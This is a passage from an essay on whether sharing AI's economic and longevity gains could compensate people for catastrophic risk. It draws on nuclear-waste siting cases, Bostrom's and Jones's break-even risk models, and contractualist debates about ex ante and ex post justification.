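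SKB, Sweden's nuclear waste company, chose Östhammar for its spent-fuel repository because of the rock there. The local council still had a veto, and voted only in October 2020, after the safety authority had spent years reviewing the plans. It approved the repository by 38 votes to 7. The national government gave permission in 2022, and construction began in 2025. Oskarshamn, which already stores the country's spent fuel, agreed to host the plant that will seal the fuel in copper canisters.

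### Skull Valley

In 1997 the leaders of the Skull Valley Band of Goshute, a tribe of about 120 people in Utah, leased part of their reservation to a group of electricity companies. The companies wanted to store up to 40,000 tonnes of spent nuclear fuel there above ground. They never disclosed the payment, though the press often put it in the tens of millions of dollars. A nerve-gas testing ground and other hazardous sites were already near the valley. Supporters of the lease saw few other ways to earn an income, while opponents within the Band disputed whether its members had properly approved it.

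Utah's government fought the project for years. Nobody had asked for the state's consent, it had no nuclear plants, and fighter jets trained nearby. The federal nuclear regulator studied the chance of a jet crashing into the site and granted a licence in 2006. By then Congress had created a wilderness area across the planned railway route, and later that year the Interior Department rejected both the lease and an alternative route for the fuel. A judge overturned those decisions in 2010, but the companies never built the facility.

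### Does payment work only after people accept the safety case?

Researchers who study siting often conclude that payments reduce opposition only once people believe the facility is safe. A survey of 1,001 Nevadans about Yucca Mountain, the proposed national nuclear waste repository, supports this. *Public attitudes toward siting a high-level nuclear waste repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) reports that an annual payment did not significantly reduce opposition. People's answers depended on how seriously they took the risk to future generations and whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely. The researchers suggested strict federal standards and local control over the repository.

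Sweden's experience fits too, since SKB succeeded where people were used to nuclear plants. A more recent Swiss survey, gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* (2024), also fits. Most people near the new proposed site, Nördlich Lägern, were willing to accept the repository and trusted the experts, although only a minority of the population expected the host region to benefit economically. Nagra commissioned the survey, so its results deserve some caution.

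After a series of failures, Gyeongju voted by a landslide to host the waste facility. The government had greatly increased the money, which may explain the result. But it had also removed the most dangerous waste from the plan and given residents a vote, and nobody can tell from one case which change mattered most. The votes also can't show that trust came before the money. Residents who want 300 billion won for their town have a motive to decide that the waste is safe, so some of their apparent acceptance may reflect distorted judgement of the risk.

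The evidence better supports a weaker version of the finding, that payment rarely persuades people to accept a project they think is dangerous but can help settle the terms of one they would tolerate. At each site that went ahead, most of the money went to a local government or a First Nation rather than to individuals as cash.

The cases also differ in how much the people who were paid overlapped with the people who could stop the project. Wolfenschiessen and the leaders of the Skull Valley Band agreed to host facilities, but both projects failed because a larger surrounding population bore some of the risk for little or no money. In Ignace, Wabigoon Lake and Östhammar, the communities that received the benefits also held the decisive local votes.

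### What carries over to AI

Paying everyone alive would solve the problem of angry neighbours, because none would be left out. But under the American funds, the girl in Azerbaijan would, like Engelberg, be exposed to the risk without being paid. The siting cases also suggest that developers should get an independent safety review before they discuss dividends, because people may take it as a warning if developers offer money first.

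The rest of the process depends on being able to build the facility somewhere else. When Malå refused, SKB left and Malå was safe from the repository. If Azerbaijan banned AI tomorrow, the girl would be just as exposed to a catastrophe that started in California. Nobody can escape this risk by withdrawing from an agreement, and a developer could not build a dangerous system at another site without endangering her. Her refusal would protect her only if it stopped the project everywhere, which raises the problem of individual vetoes.

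Nuclear waste already exists, so a resident of Wolfenschiessen could reasonably feel a duty to help store it, since voting no would not make it disappear. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, and refusing to build it leaves nothing dangerous for another town to take. People who discuss siting usually assume that the facility is worth building. *NW Facillity Siting Public Opposition*, an essay on nuclear waste, states this assumption explicitly and adds that a facility with negative total net benefits "is just a bad idea", whatever the neighbours think. Whether superintelligence is worth building is still in dispute.

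AI companies now sign something like host community agreements for data centres. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township in Michigan refused to rezone farmland for a data centre meant for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer sued, and the township settled in October. The developer agreed to pay about $14 million, mostly for fire services, farmland preservation and community projects, and to accept limits on water use and noise. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to keep its data centres from raising residents' electricity bills, to replace more water than the centres used, and to stop asking towns for property tax breaks.

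These can be good bargains, because power, water and noise are local burdens that a town avoids by keeping a data centre out. A town can't avoid catastrophic risk this way, because the models trained in Saline would endanger people in Baku as much as people in Michigan. The agreement doesn't cover that risk for either group. If the township had kept the data centre out, the developer could have built it in another county. Residents would then have kept their farmland, but they would have gone without the $14 million and faced the same risk of catastrophe.

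## Can gains that arrive only if there is no catastrophe make up for the risk of one?

Saline Township keeps its $14 million however AI turns out, but most of the larger offers pay only if things go well. The Windfall Clause pays only after a firm has made enormous profits, and the girl in Azerbaijan gets no share if AI kills her. These offers seem to pay only people who turn out not to need compensation.

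This objection can mean that nobody can compensate the victims after a catastrophe, which is plainly true of extinction. It can also mean that the prospect of a gain can't outweigh the risk beforehand. Philosophers call judgements based on what actually happens to people *ex post*, and judgements based on people's prospects before the outcome is known *ex ante*.

The fact that the gains can't compensate anyone after a catastrophe doesn't prove that the risk wasn't worth taking. A patient who dies during heart surgery gets none of the benefit, and nobody can compensate her, but the operation may still have been a good bet beforehand. Whether AI is a good bet for someone depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how much they stand to gain and what would happen to them without AI. Even if the bet is good, whether a developer may make it on their behalf is a separate question.

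### Trading years of life for years of life

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also compares AI to risky surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and almost everyone alive now will die within a century unless medicine improves enormously. A superintelligence that remained under control might cure ageing. He considers only people who already exist, and his simplest model offers them a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it:

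1. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average.
2. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.
3. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.
4. If the chance of failure is *x*, launching gives people (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average. This is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below about 97%.

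If success added only 20 years, people would have 60 years instead of 40, and the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The general rule allows the quality of life to change too. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death without superintelligence and m₁ the chance after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. Launching now then beats never launching if:

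x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

In an online discussion, a critic described the 97% figure as the risk that would be acceptable under the model. Bostrom replied that this description could be highly misleading, because the model shows only that life expectancy would rise under its assumptions. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he also advised readers against "fixating too much on all the specific numbers".

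The critic had good reason to press Bostrom. Suppose someone offered to kill a random 97% of humanity for certain and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would be the same as in a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone, but almost anyone would call the offer monstrous. Bostrom answered that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the offer would leave people with extremely unequal lives. Both points are fair, but they also show that a rise in life expectancy can't by itself make a risk acceptable.

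#### Discounting and diminishing value

The 97% also depends on treating a year of life in the 31st century as just as valuable as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and few would risk immediate death on a coin flip to double their remaining lifespan. Bostrom adds both attitudes to later versions of his model. His medium settings reduce the value of future years by 3% a year and make a doubled lifespan only about 1.7 times as valuable. Applying those settings to the choice between now and never gives these results:

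| Life after a successful launch | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all valued equally | 97% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, with diminishing value | 35% |
| The same, with each year twice as good as now | 61% |
| 60 years, all valued equally | 33% |
| 60 years, discounted at 3% a year | 15% |

Discounting accounts for most of the difference. At 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and the original 40 are worth about 18, so a successful launch would give people less than twice what they already have. None of these settings is obviously correct, but the 97% figure depends on the ones most favourable to launching.

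### Launching later

"Never" is a poor alternative to compare with, because a developer could also wait until the technology is safer. Waiting costs lives too, since people keep dying of other causes. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, p* is about 19%. At that point the gain and loss from another year of work balance, because the work would cut the risk by roughly two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die that year, most of whom would have survived the launch.

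| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 4 years |

If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, waiting is better than launching immediately at any risk above 19%, even though launching immediately is better than never launching at any risk up to 97%. The waits are still short, and nobody in this model would wait for the risk to fall to one in a thousand, because too many people would die in the meantime.

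Discounting the future usually favours a longer wait. At 3% a year, the eight-month wait in the table becomes 2.6 years. But if life after the launch would be ten times as good, impatient people want to reach it sooner, and the same discounting raises the risk at which they should launch from 19% to 32%. Waiting is also more attractive if each added year of life is worth less than the one before, because people who already have decades left then gain less from the extra centuries.

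Bostrom's more detailed models divide the wait before launch into the time spent building the system and a pause once it is ready. He expects safety research to go fastest during the pause, when researchers can test the system directly, so he favours building it quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years. He acknowledges that this only works if whoever controls the system is willing to stop when the tests go badly. He also warns that a badly run pause could push development into secret or military projects, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

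A cure for ageing might also arrive without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if researchers were confident of cutting age-related decline by 90% within five years, people could wait 50 years for a safer launch, and fewer would die because of the wait than die in ten years at today's rates. Several critics complained that he never estimates how likely this is. He replied that longevity research has been slow so far, but agreed that progress there would justify waiting longer. Much of the case for taking a large risk soon depends on the unproven assumption that superintelligence is the only way to live much longer.

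### If people receive only money

The Windfall Clause and the public wealth funds would give people money, not 1,400 years of life. Extra money loses value much faster than extra years do, because a person who already has plenty of money gains little from more.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) provides a way to compare the gains with the risk. American estimates put the value of a year of life at around $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. If we set the value of being dead at 0 and measure consumption as a multiple *c* of today's level, a year of life today is worth about 6.

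The result then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called relative risk aversion. When it is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same value, and a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c*. A tenfold rise in consumption increases that from 6 to 8.3, so the break-even risk is 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28%.

At a relative risk aversion of 2, each doubling of consumption is worth half as much as the one before, and a year of life is worth 7 − 1/*c*, which stays below 7 however rich people become. So no rise in consumption can make up for a risk above 1 − 6/7, or about 14%.

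| Consumption rises | Risk aversion of 1 | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 10-fold | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 100-fold | 43% | 14% | 8% |
| Without limit | 100% | 14% | 8% |

The bottom-left figure means that people with logarithmic utility would accept any risk short of certain death for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and probably few people would take a 99% chance of death to become infinitely rich.

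#### Jones's own results

The table assumes that without AI, people would stay at today's living standards forever. Jones lets the ordinary economy keep growing at 2% a year, so people would become much richer anyway. With a risk aversion of 2, this halves the highest risk of catastrophe they should accept to 7.1%, even if AI delivers infinite consumption at once. If AI only raises growth to 10% a year, the limit is 4.9%. With a risk aversion of 3, those limits fall to 2.6% and 1.9%.

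He then supposes that AI also halves the yearly death rate, which in his model raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With 10% growth, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% at a risk aversion of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% at a risk aversion of 3. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, so longer lives can offset a much larger risk than higher consumption can.

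In an earlier version of the model, people choose how long to run an AI that brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction every year. With logarithmic utility, they run it for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold if they survive but carries a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. With a risk aversion of 2, they stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they never start in either case. Jones made up both yearly risks for illustration and says his models aren't meant to settle whether to shut AI down, but they show how easily a plausible change in the assumptions can reverse the answer.

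Dario Amodei, one of the people building AI, has given a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). His figure isn't directly comparable with the extinction risks in these models, because such a catastrophe might fall short of extinction. If it did mean extinction, even the bottom of his range would exceed 7.1%, the highest risk that Jones finds infinite wealth could offset at a risk aversion of 2.

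#### Poorer people

These limits are for the average American. Someone who consumes a quarter as much would value a year of life at 3 on the same scale, if her risk aversion is also 2. Unlimited wealth could raise that to 7, so it could offset a risk of up to 57%. Jones notes that poor people have more reason to gamble on a large rise in living standards.

But three-quarters of that gain would come from reaching Americans' current living standards, which ordinary growth or aid could provide without superintelligence. The rest of the gain offsets only the same 14%. So when a developer points out how much the girl would gain from becoming rich, most of that gain is something people could give her without endangering her.

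### Who would get the longer lives?

Bostrom assumes that everybody gets the new medicine. If only one person in ten did, and everyone else lived another 40 years, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years, so launching would raise average life expectancy at any risk of catastrophe up to 77%. But any risk would be too high for the nine in ten who missed out, because they could lose 40 years and would gain none.

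Sharing therefore matters a great deal if the benefit is a longer life. A developer who relies on this argument needs a credible plan to get the treatment to the girl's village. A dividend wouldn't be a good substitute unless it could buy the treatment. Bostrom sets aside most questions about who gains, although he considers how people's interests differ with age, health and wealth.

The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. Some critics replied that a few powerful people might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else permanently. If life under such a regime were worse than death, the break-even risks would be lower.

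### What people want besides a long life

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the model leaves out most of what people care about. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000 (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*). That is a guess, and people might answer differently if they were seriously ill or the treatment already existed. But many people want their grandchildren to live and humanity to continue, and a calculation of their own life expectancy doesn't count either wish.

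Bostrom expects people's concerns for their families to roughly cancel out, since a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they want an earlier one for hers. This conclusion seems hasty, because a grandchild who dies at five loses far more than a grandmother who dies at 85, and the whole family may be unwilling to risk losing everyone at once.

The comparison with surgery also fails because a heart patient can weigh the surgeon's figures against her own wishes and refuse the operation, while people exposed to the risks of AI don't get that choice. Häggström calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in his paper. A calculation of people's interests can be correct without covering consent, but it isn't enough to justify going ahead.

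### Future generations

If only people alive today count, delay looks very harmful, because most of them will die during a long wait. If future people count too, a delay of 30 years does much less harm, since people born later can enjoy the same benefits. Extinction becomes far worse, because none of those future people would ever live.

In a model by Binder that Bostrom summarises in a footnote, the only aim is human survival. The best time to launch is then when another year of safety work would cut the risk from AI by only as much as that year's risk of extinction from other causes. Suppose the risk from other causes is 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The best wait is about 29 years, by which time the risk from AI is just under 1%. With the same safety progress, the best wait in Bostrom's basic model is eight months.

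Concern for the future doesn't always favour caution. Jones describes a world where the same number of people are born each year and AI would double their lifespans. Someone who valued all generations equally would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction for this, because every later generation would benefit. But this again compares launching now with never launching. If humanity could gain the same lifespans after 30 years of safety work, a long future would be a strong reason to wait.

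Bostrom's early work made the future of humanity central to the study of existential risk, and he is open about leaving it out here. Häggström calls the passage that explains this choice a "deniability clause", saying it lets Bostrom present a reckless conclusion without taking responsibility for it. In the online discussion, Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the narrow view all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some weight in a larger moral view, and that governments are closer to it than to valuing everyone who might ever live.

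Working out what one moral view implies is reasonable, but including what this paper omits changes the best wait from under a year to decades. Anyone using the paper to set policy would therefore need the missing half. Bostrom had planned to write that half but has said he may never do so.

### Taking the risk again and again

All the break-even figures for a single launch apply only if humanity takes the risk once. But developers release new models several times a year, and each release could carry its own risk.

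The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that everyone name their "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept from continued AI development. His own is 2%, partly because he hopes AI could save humanity from other dangers, according to *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025). Häggström won't name his own figure, but says the current risk is far above it and that developers should have to show before each release that the risk is small.

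He also warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If OpenAI may take a 2% risk with one model, it may presumably do so with the next, and so may its competitors. After 35 releases at 2% each, humanity's chance of having survived is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. To keep the total risk from 35 equally dangerous releases within 2%, each could carry a risk of at most about 1 in 1,700.

This calculation assumes that the risks are independent, but they may largely depend on the same unknown, such as whether current safety methods work on systems much smarter than people. If those methods work, the 35th release may be about as safe as the first, and the total risk would be well below 51%. Most releases so far have also probably carried far less than a 2% risk. But Häggström's main point still holds, because a limit on the total risk is useless if each company allows itself the full amount.

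The danger can also grow while nobody releases anything new. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the risk of having a dangerous system in use as a separate risk, which builds up for as long as the system runs. A 1% chance of catastrophe each month adds up to about 11% over a year and 45% over five years.

Benefits don't add up the way risks do. If one company's system cures ageing, a rival can't justify adding another 2% risk of catastrophe by offering the same cure.

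### Gains that come before the danger

Money that people receive in advance avoids the original objection, because even those who later die get to enjoy it. Suppose that the girl has 40 years left, the danger comes in 20 years, and AI would raise her consumption tenfold. For comparison with the earlier figures, suppose also that she values a year of life at six times her yearly consumption. With logarithmic utility, a rise that starts only after the danger has passed offsets a risk of 28%. If the rise starts today, she gets 20 years of higher consumption even if the catastrophe happens, and it offsets a risk of 55%. With a risk aversion of 2, paying early raises the largest risk that any amount of money can offset from 14% to 29%. But as with today's chatbots, the early gain counts in favour of the risk only if she couldn't have it without the danger.

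The early payments now under discussion are also far smaller. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, uses the value that American policymakers put on a life, about $10 million, to calculate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. At that rate, the $2,350 per American from Altman's 5% stakes would cover a risk of about 1 in 4,300. The $20,600 from Sanders's stock tax would cover a risk of about 1 in 490, which is close to the lowest estimate of an American's risk by 2100 under the slow-progress forecast but well below the risk under the fast-progress forecast. Both sums are the value of shares held by a fund, so people could spend the money before a catastrophe only if the fund sold the shares in time.

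Money available before the danger arrives could pay for safety work instead. Jones finds that in most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk would be worthwhile, even if we gave no weight to future generations.

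## If everyone gains in expectation, may the risk be imposed?

Suppose a developer shared the gains from AI so widely that everyone alive could expect to be better off with it than without it. The girl in Azerbaijan would still face some chance of dying in a catastrophe, but the longer life and higher income she could expect if things went well would be worth more to her than avoiding that risk. The developer could then tell each person that the project was a good bet for them. If that made it permissible to impose the risk, sharing the gains would be almost enough to justify it.

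A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would probably approve unless there were a better option. But utilitarians let gains to some people outweigh the ruin of others, which many philosophers reject. The developer's argument seems to avoid that problem because it is based on each person's expected gain. Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon set out in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, is a good test of the argument because it requires us to justify our acts to each person.

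### Justifying an act to each person

On Scanlon's view, an act is permissible if it is allowed by principles that no one could reasonably reject. You may object to a principle only on your own behalf, and your objection is as strong as the burden the principle puts on you. You cannot reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, recounts Scanlon's example of a television worker suffering very painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If we could add up the viewers' annoyance, enough viewers would outweigh his agony. Contractualists don't let the viewers outweigh him, because no single viewer has a complaint anywhere near as strong as his.

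Contractualists disagree about when to measure a person's complaint against a risk. *Ex ante* contractualists, including Aaron James and Johann Frick, measure it by the person's prospects. If a policy gives you a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, your complaint is a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death. *Ex post* contractualists measure it by the outcome they expect. If somebody will almost certainly die, that person has a full complaint, even though nobody yet knows who it is. Scanlon first defended the ex post view and later changed his mind.

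### Frick's vaccines

Frick's best-known cases involve a virus that will kill one million children unless we produce a vaccine. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, combines them into a choice between three:

- *Vaccine 1* saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- *Vaccine 2* gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others.
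- *Vaccine 3* fully protects 999,000 children but is certain to fail for 1,000 others, and we know who they are.

An ex post contractualist chooses Vaccine 1, because about 1,000 children will die under either of the others and dying is much worse than losing the use of a leg. Frick prefers Vaccine 2, then Vaccine 1, then Vaccine 3.

His argument starts with a single sick child, Ann. Suppose that life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 to her, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 10. Vaccine 1 gives her 8. Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose it. If more children fall ill with the same prospects, even a million of them, Vaccine 2 is still best for each child. Whatever happens, we can tell every family that we did what was best for their child given what we knew. With Vaccine 3, we couldn't say that to the families of the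 1,000 children for whom it was certain to fail.

The *ex ante Pareto principle* is the general rule that we should choose an option if it gives every person a higher expected value than any alternative would. The developer's argument relies on the same rule.

The ex ante view also fits ordinary life better. James points out that we let ambulances break traffic rules, although they sometimes hit people, because each of us has a good chance of needing one. Air travel is a harder case, since parts occasionally fall off planes and injure people who never fly. An ex post contractualist would apparently have to ban air travel. Elizabeth Ashford objects that avoiding every such risk would be extremely burdensome. Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many contractualist principles add up harms under another name, and that the rest would forbid all action if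 applied to everyday risks.

#### Frick's limits

Frick thinks a policy can be wrong even if it improves everyone's prospects. Suppose a government picks a few people at random each year and forces them to undergo dangerous medical experiments. If the results saved enough lives, this policy could improve everyone's prospects before the draw. Frick rules it out with what he calls the *decomposition test*, which requires each voluntary step in a policy to be justifiable to every person at the time someone takes it. The policy fails this test because, once the draw is over, nobody can justify the experiment to a person who was picked by telling him it is a good bet for him.

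Under this test, an AI developer could not calculate everyone's prospects once and rely on the answer for years. If safety tests showed that a system was more dangerous than expected, or the developer learned that its cures would never reach poor countries, it would have to justify its next step to the people whose prospects had worsened.

According to Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019), Frick also doesn't treat contractualism as a complete account of right and wrong, but as a description of one kind of reason that makes acts right. So even if a developer could justify the risk to each person in Frick's sense, imposing it might still be wrong for some other reason.

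### Victims nobody can name

Rüger mainly objects that Frick makes permissibility depend too much on what we happen to know. Suppose we test the million children, find that Vaccine 3 will fail for exactly 1,000 of them, and then lose the file in a computer failure. As far as anyone can tell, each child now has a 99.9% chance that the vaccine will work, so on Frick's view we may use it. It is hard to believe that losing the file could make using the vaccine permissible.

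In another of Rüger's cases, a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You can let him shoot at Zeta, who will die because her box has ordinary glass. Or you can let him shoot at the other 25, who will survive behind thicker glass but be disfigured, with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. If you refuse to choose, he kills everyone. Any contractualist will spare Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one, each hostage has an expected well-being of 9.62 if he shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. An ex ante contractualist must therefore let him kill the person in the weak box. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change the answer, and he seems right.

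Steuwer's solution uses the objective chances people face, regardless of what anyone knows. The hostage in the weak box is *doomed*, because they will certainly die if the villain shoots there. A doomed person has a full complaint even if nobody knows who they are. Someone who dies in a truly random accident is only *luckless*, and their complaint is as small as the risk they faced.

He supports this with a wartime story that may not be true. Pilots at an air base had only a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Choosing half of them by lot for one-way flights with extra bombs, and sparing the rest, would have given every pilot a one in two chance before the draw, but the base refused. Steuwer thinks the best explanation is that the plan would have doomed half the pilots.

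Steuwer's view still permits driving and flying, because nothing about a person today settles whether a car will hit them next year. But it strangely implies that a vaccine killing ten people may be acceptable if the deaths come from random mutations and unacceptable if they come from an undetected genetic weakness. He accepts this, but the victims' families might not see why the biological cause of the deaths should matter.

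Suikkanen keeps the ex post view but counts living under a risk as a burden in itself. If someone plays Russian roulette on you, you can complain about the risk even if the gun doesn't fire, and about both the risk and the injury if it does. This lets Suikkanen defend Vaccine 2, because children given Vaccine 1 end up paralysed and also lived under a near certainty of paralysis. The argument works only if the risk counts for a lot, and it comes close to counting the same paralysis twice. But the Russian roulette example is convincing, and it suggests that even if AI turns out well, the girl in Azerbaijan will be able to complain that a developer risked her life.

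### Paying before or after the harm

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, asks what Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm to falling aircraft debris, is owed under ex ante contractualism. Ten million people who gain nothing from air travel live under the flight paths. Each has a one in a million chance of such an injury, so about ten will be hurt. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. The airlines could pay that sum to each injured person, or they could pay everyone at risk 50 cents and give Jeb nothing more.

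Both schemes cost about $5 million, and both are worth 50 cents to each person beforehand. Someone who cares only about expected value therefore has no reason to reject the 50 cents, and should prefer the payment if the airlines raise it to a dollar. Endörfer concludes that ex ante contractualists can't explain what is wrong with telling Jeb, after he loses his arm, that he has already had his dollar. He calls this result callous.

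One objection is that most people are risk-averse and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer answers that a somewhat larger advance payment would persuade them to give it up. That is probably true of a one in a million risk, but it is less clear for a 1 in 100 risk, where sensible people might demand far more than the expected loss. People without insurance might also need help if they were harmed, but a duty to give Jeb emergency aid would not pay for an artificial arm or replace his lost income.

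Most offers to share AI's gains resemble the 50 cents, because they would pay people the same amount whether or not AI had hurt them. This wouldn't matter if everyone died, but a catastrophe could leave billions of survivors, some of them injured or destitute. A developer who took Endörfer's objection seriously would set aside money for these people, in a form that could survive the disaster, before paying dividends to everyone else.

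### Separate risks and a shared risk

Most philosophers in this debate discuss risks that kill some people and spare others. Extinction is different, so it helps to compare two policies that would each give every survivor an extra year of healthy life:

- *Separate risks:* each of 8 billion people has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed. About 800,000 will die, and the true number will almost certainly be within 3,000 of that.
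- *A shared risk:* there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 8 billion will die. Otherwise nobody will.

Both policies cause 800,000 expected deaths and give each person the same prospect. For someone with 40 years left, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death shortens expected life by about a day and a half, so gaining an extra year far outweighs that loss.

Ex ante contractualists judge policies only by each person's prospects, so they can't distinguish between these two. If Frick would permit one, he has no contractualist reason to forbid the other.

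Many ex post contractualists can distinguish separate risks from a shared one, but they end up more lenient towards the risk of extinction. With separate risks, about 800,000 people lose 40 years each so that others can have one more year. Each victim's complaint against the policy is far stronger than the complaint a survivor would have about missing out on the extra year, so the policy is wrong. With a shared risk, either everyone gains a year or everyone dies, so no outcome includes both a survivor who gains and a victim who loses. If we discount a complaint when the harm is unlikely to happen to anybody, even the worst-off person's complaint is equivalent to losing a day and a half, which the extra year outweighs.

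Steuwer uses a similar case against ex post contractualism. A gas has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing all 40 million Californians, so its expected death toll is one, the same as that of a policy certain to kill one random Californian. He argues that ex post contractualists should want to treat the two policies alike, because a death is just as bad however many others die. But they can do so only by adding up 40 million tiny complaints against the gas. They then need a reason not to add up the football viewers' complaints and weigh them against the injured worker's, a problem close to Fried's dilemma.

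The comparison also reveals an ambiguity in Endörfer's account. He thinks ex post contractualists should worry about a harm once it is foreseeable, and he offers two tests for this, whether each of *n* people has roughly a 1 in *n* chance of suffering the harm and whether somebody will almost certainly suffer it. The two tests give similar answers for separate risks. The shared risk easily passes the first test, because each person's chance of dying is about 800,000 times higher than 1 in 8 billion, but it clearly fails the second, because the chance that anyone will die is only 1 in 10,000.

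In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) argues that ex post contractualists should stop trying to treat equal expected losses alike. Suppose you must either fire a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at the person in front of you, or destroy an opaque box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. Zameska says you should destroy the box. If you fired and the box was empty, you would have endangered a real person to protect nobody, and you couldn't justify that to them. This reasoning seems to imply that you should destroy the box even if it might hold a hundred people. Zameska admits that this looks implausible but attributes it to the contractualist ban on adding up different people's complaints.

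This distinction doesn't separate the two policies, because we know that all 8 billion people exist. Zameska's ex post contractualists never discount a burden for being unlikely, so they would give each living person a full complaint against death under both policies and would forbid both. But they would also have to forbid many ordinary risks, which is a problem for their view.

Steuwer's answer depends on how the separate risks work. If they are truly random, nobody is doomed in advance and both policies look acceptable. If they work through a hidden genetic weakness, about 800,000 people are already doomed and have full complaints.

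| View | Separate risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frick's ex ante view | Permitted | Permitted |
| Steuwer's view, if the risk is truly random | Permitted | Permitted |
| Steuwer's view, if some people have a hidden weakness | Forbidden | Does not apply |
| Ex post, discounting harm that may happen to nobody | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Ex post, with no discounting | Forbidden | Forbidden |

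The hidden-weakness case is an imperfect analogy for AI. Whether a particular system would kill everyone may already depend on facts about how it works, in which case either everyone is doomed if someone runs it or no one is. Steuwer's argument gives full complaints to people we know are doomed but can't identify. With such a system, we can identify everyone who would die, but we don't know whether anyone is doomed.

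None of these views explains why extinction might be worse than 800,000 deaths. On Zameska's view, the loss of future generations doesn't explain it either, because we owe no justification to people who will never exist. Scanlon's theory covers only what we owe to one another, so contractualists can still care about the future of humanity, but they have to argue for it on other grounds.

AI might also cause a catastrophe that is partly separate and partly shared. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it kills a tenth of humanity at random. Each person then has a 1% chance of dying, and an ex ante contractualist weighs each person's complaint by that figure. But there is a 10% chance that *somebody* dies while others survive and benefit. An ex post contractualist who discounts for improbability would therefore treat the strongest complaint as ten times stronger than an ex ante contractualist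 would.

### Deciding as if we knew the outcome

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) object to relying on prospects alone. They consider choices where one option has a slightly higher expected value for each person, but another would leave the worst-off people much better off. One of their examples is a 2009 decision on whether to recommend mammograms.

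As Steuwer explains the objection, each person accepts the gamble only because they lack information. A guardian who looks after everyone's interests may not know who will lose, but she knows that someone will, and that this person would refuse if they knew they would lose. So she shouldn't treat their agreement as if it were fully informed.

This objection is powerful against separate risks. However those risks turn out, about 800,000 people will die so that others can gain an extra year, and the guardian can therefore object without knowing who they are. The objection is much weaker against a shared risk, because everyone would refuse if they knew the catastrophe was coming and accept if they knew it wasn't. The guardian doesn't know which is true, so she has to weigh the probabilities, as each person would.

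The objection regains much of its force if the gains are unequal. Suppose people have 40 years left without AI, and a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If it succeeds, a developer could share the gains in either of two ways:

- *A lottery:* a random one in ten people live another 1,400 years, and everyone else still has 40.
- *Equal shares:* everyone lives another 60 years.

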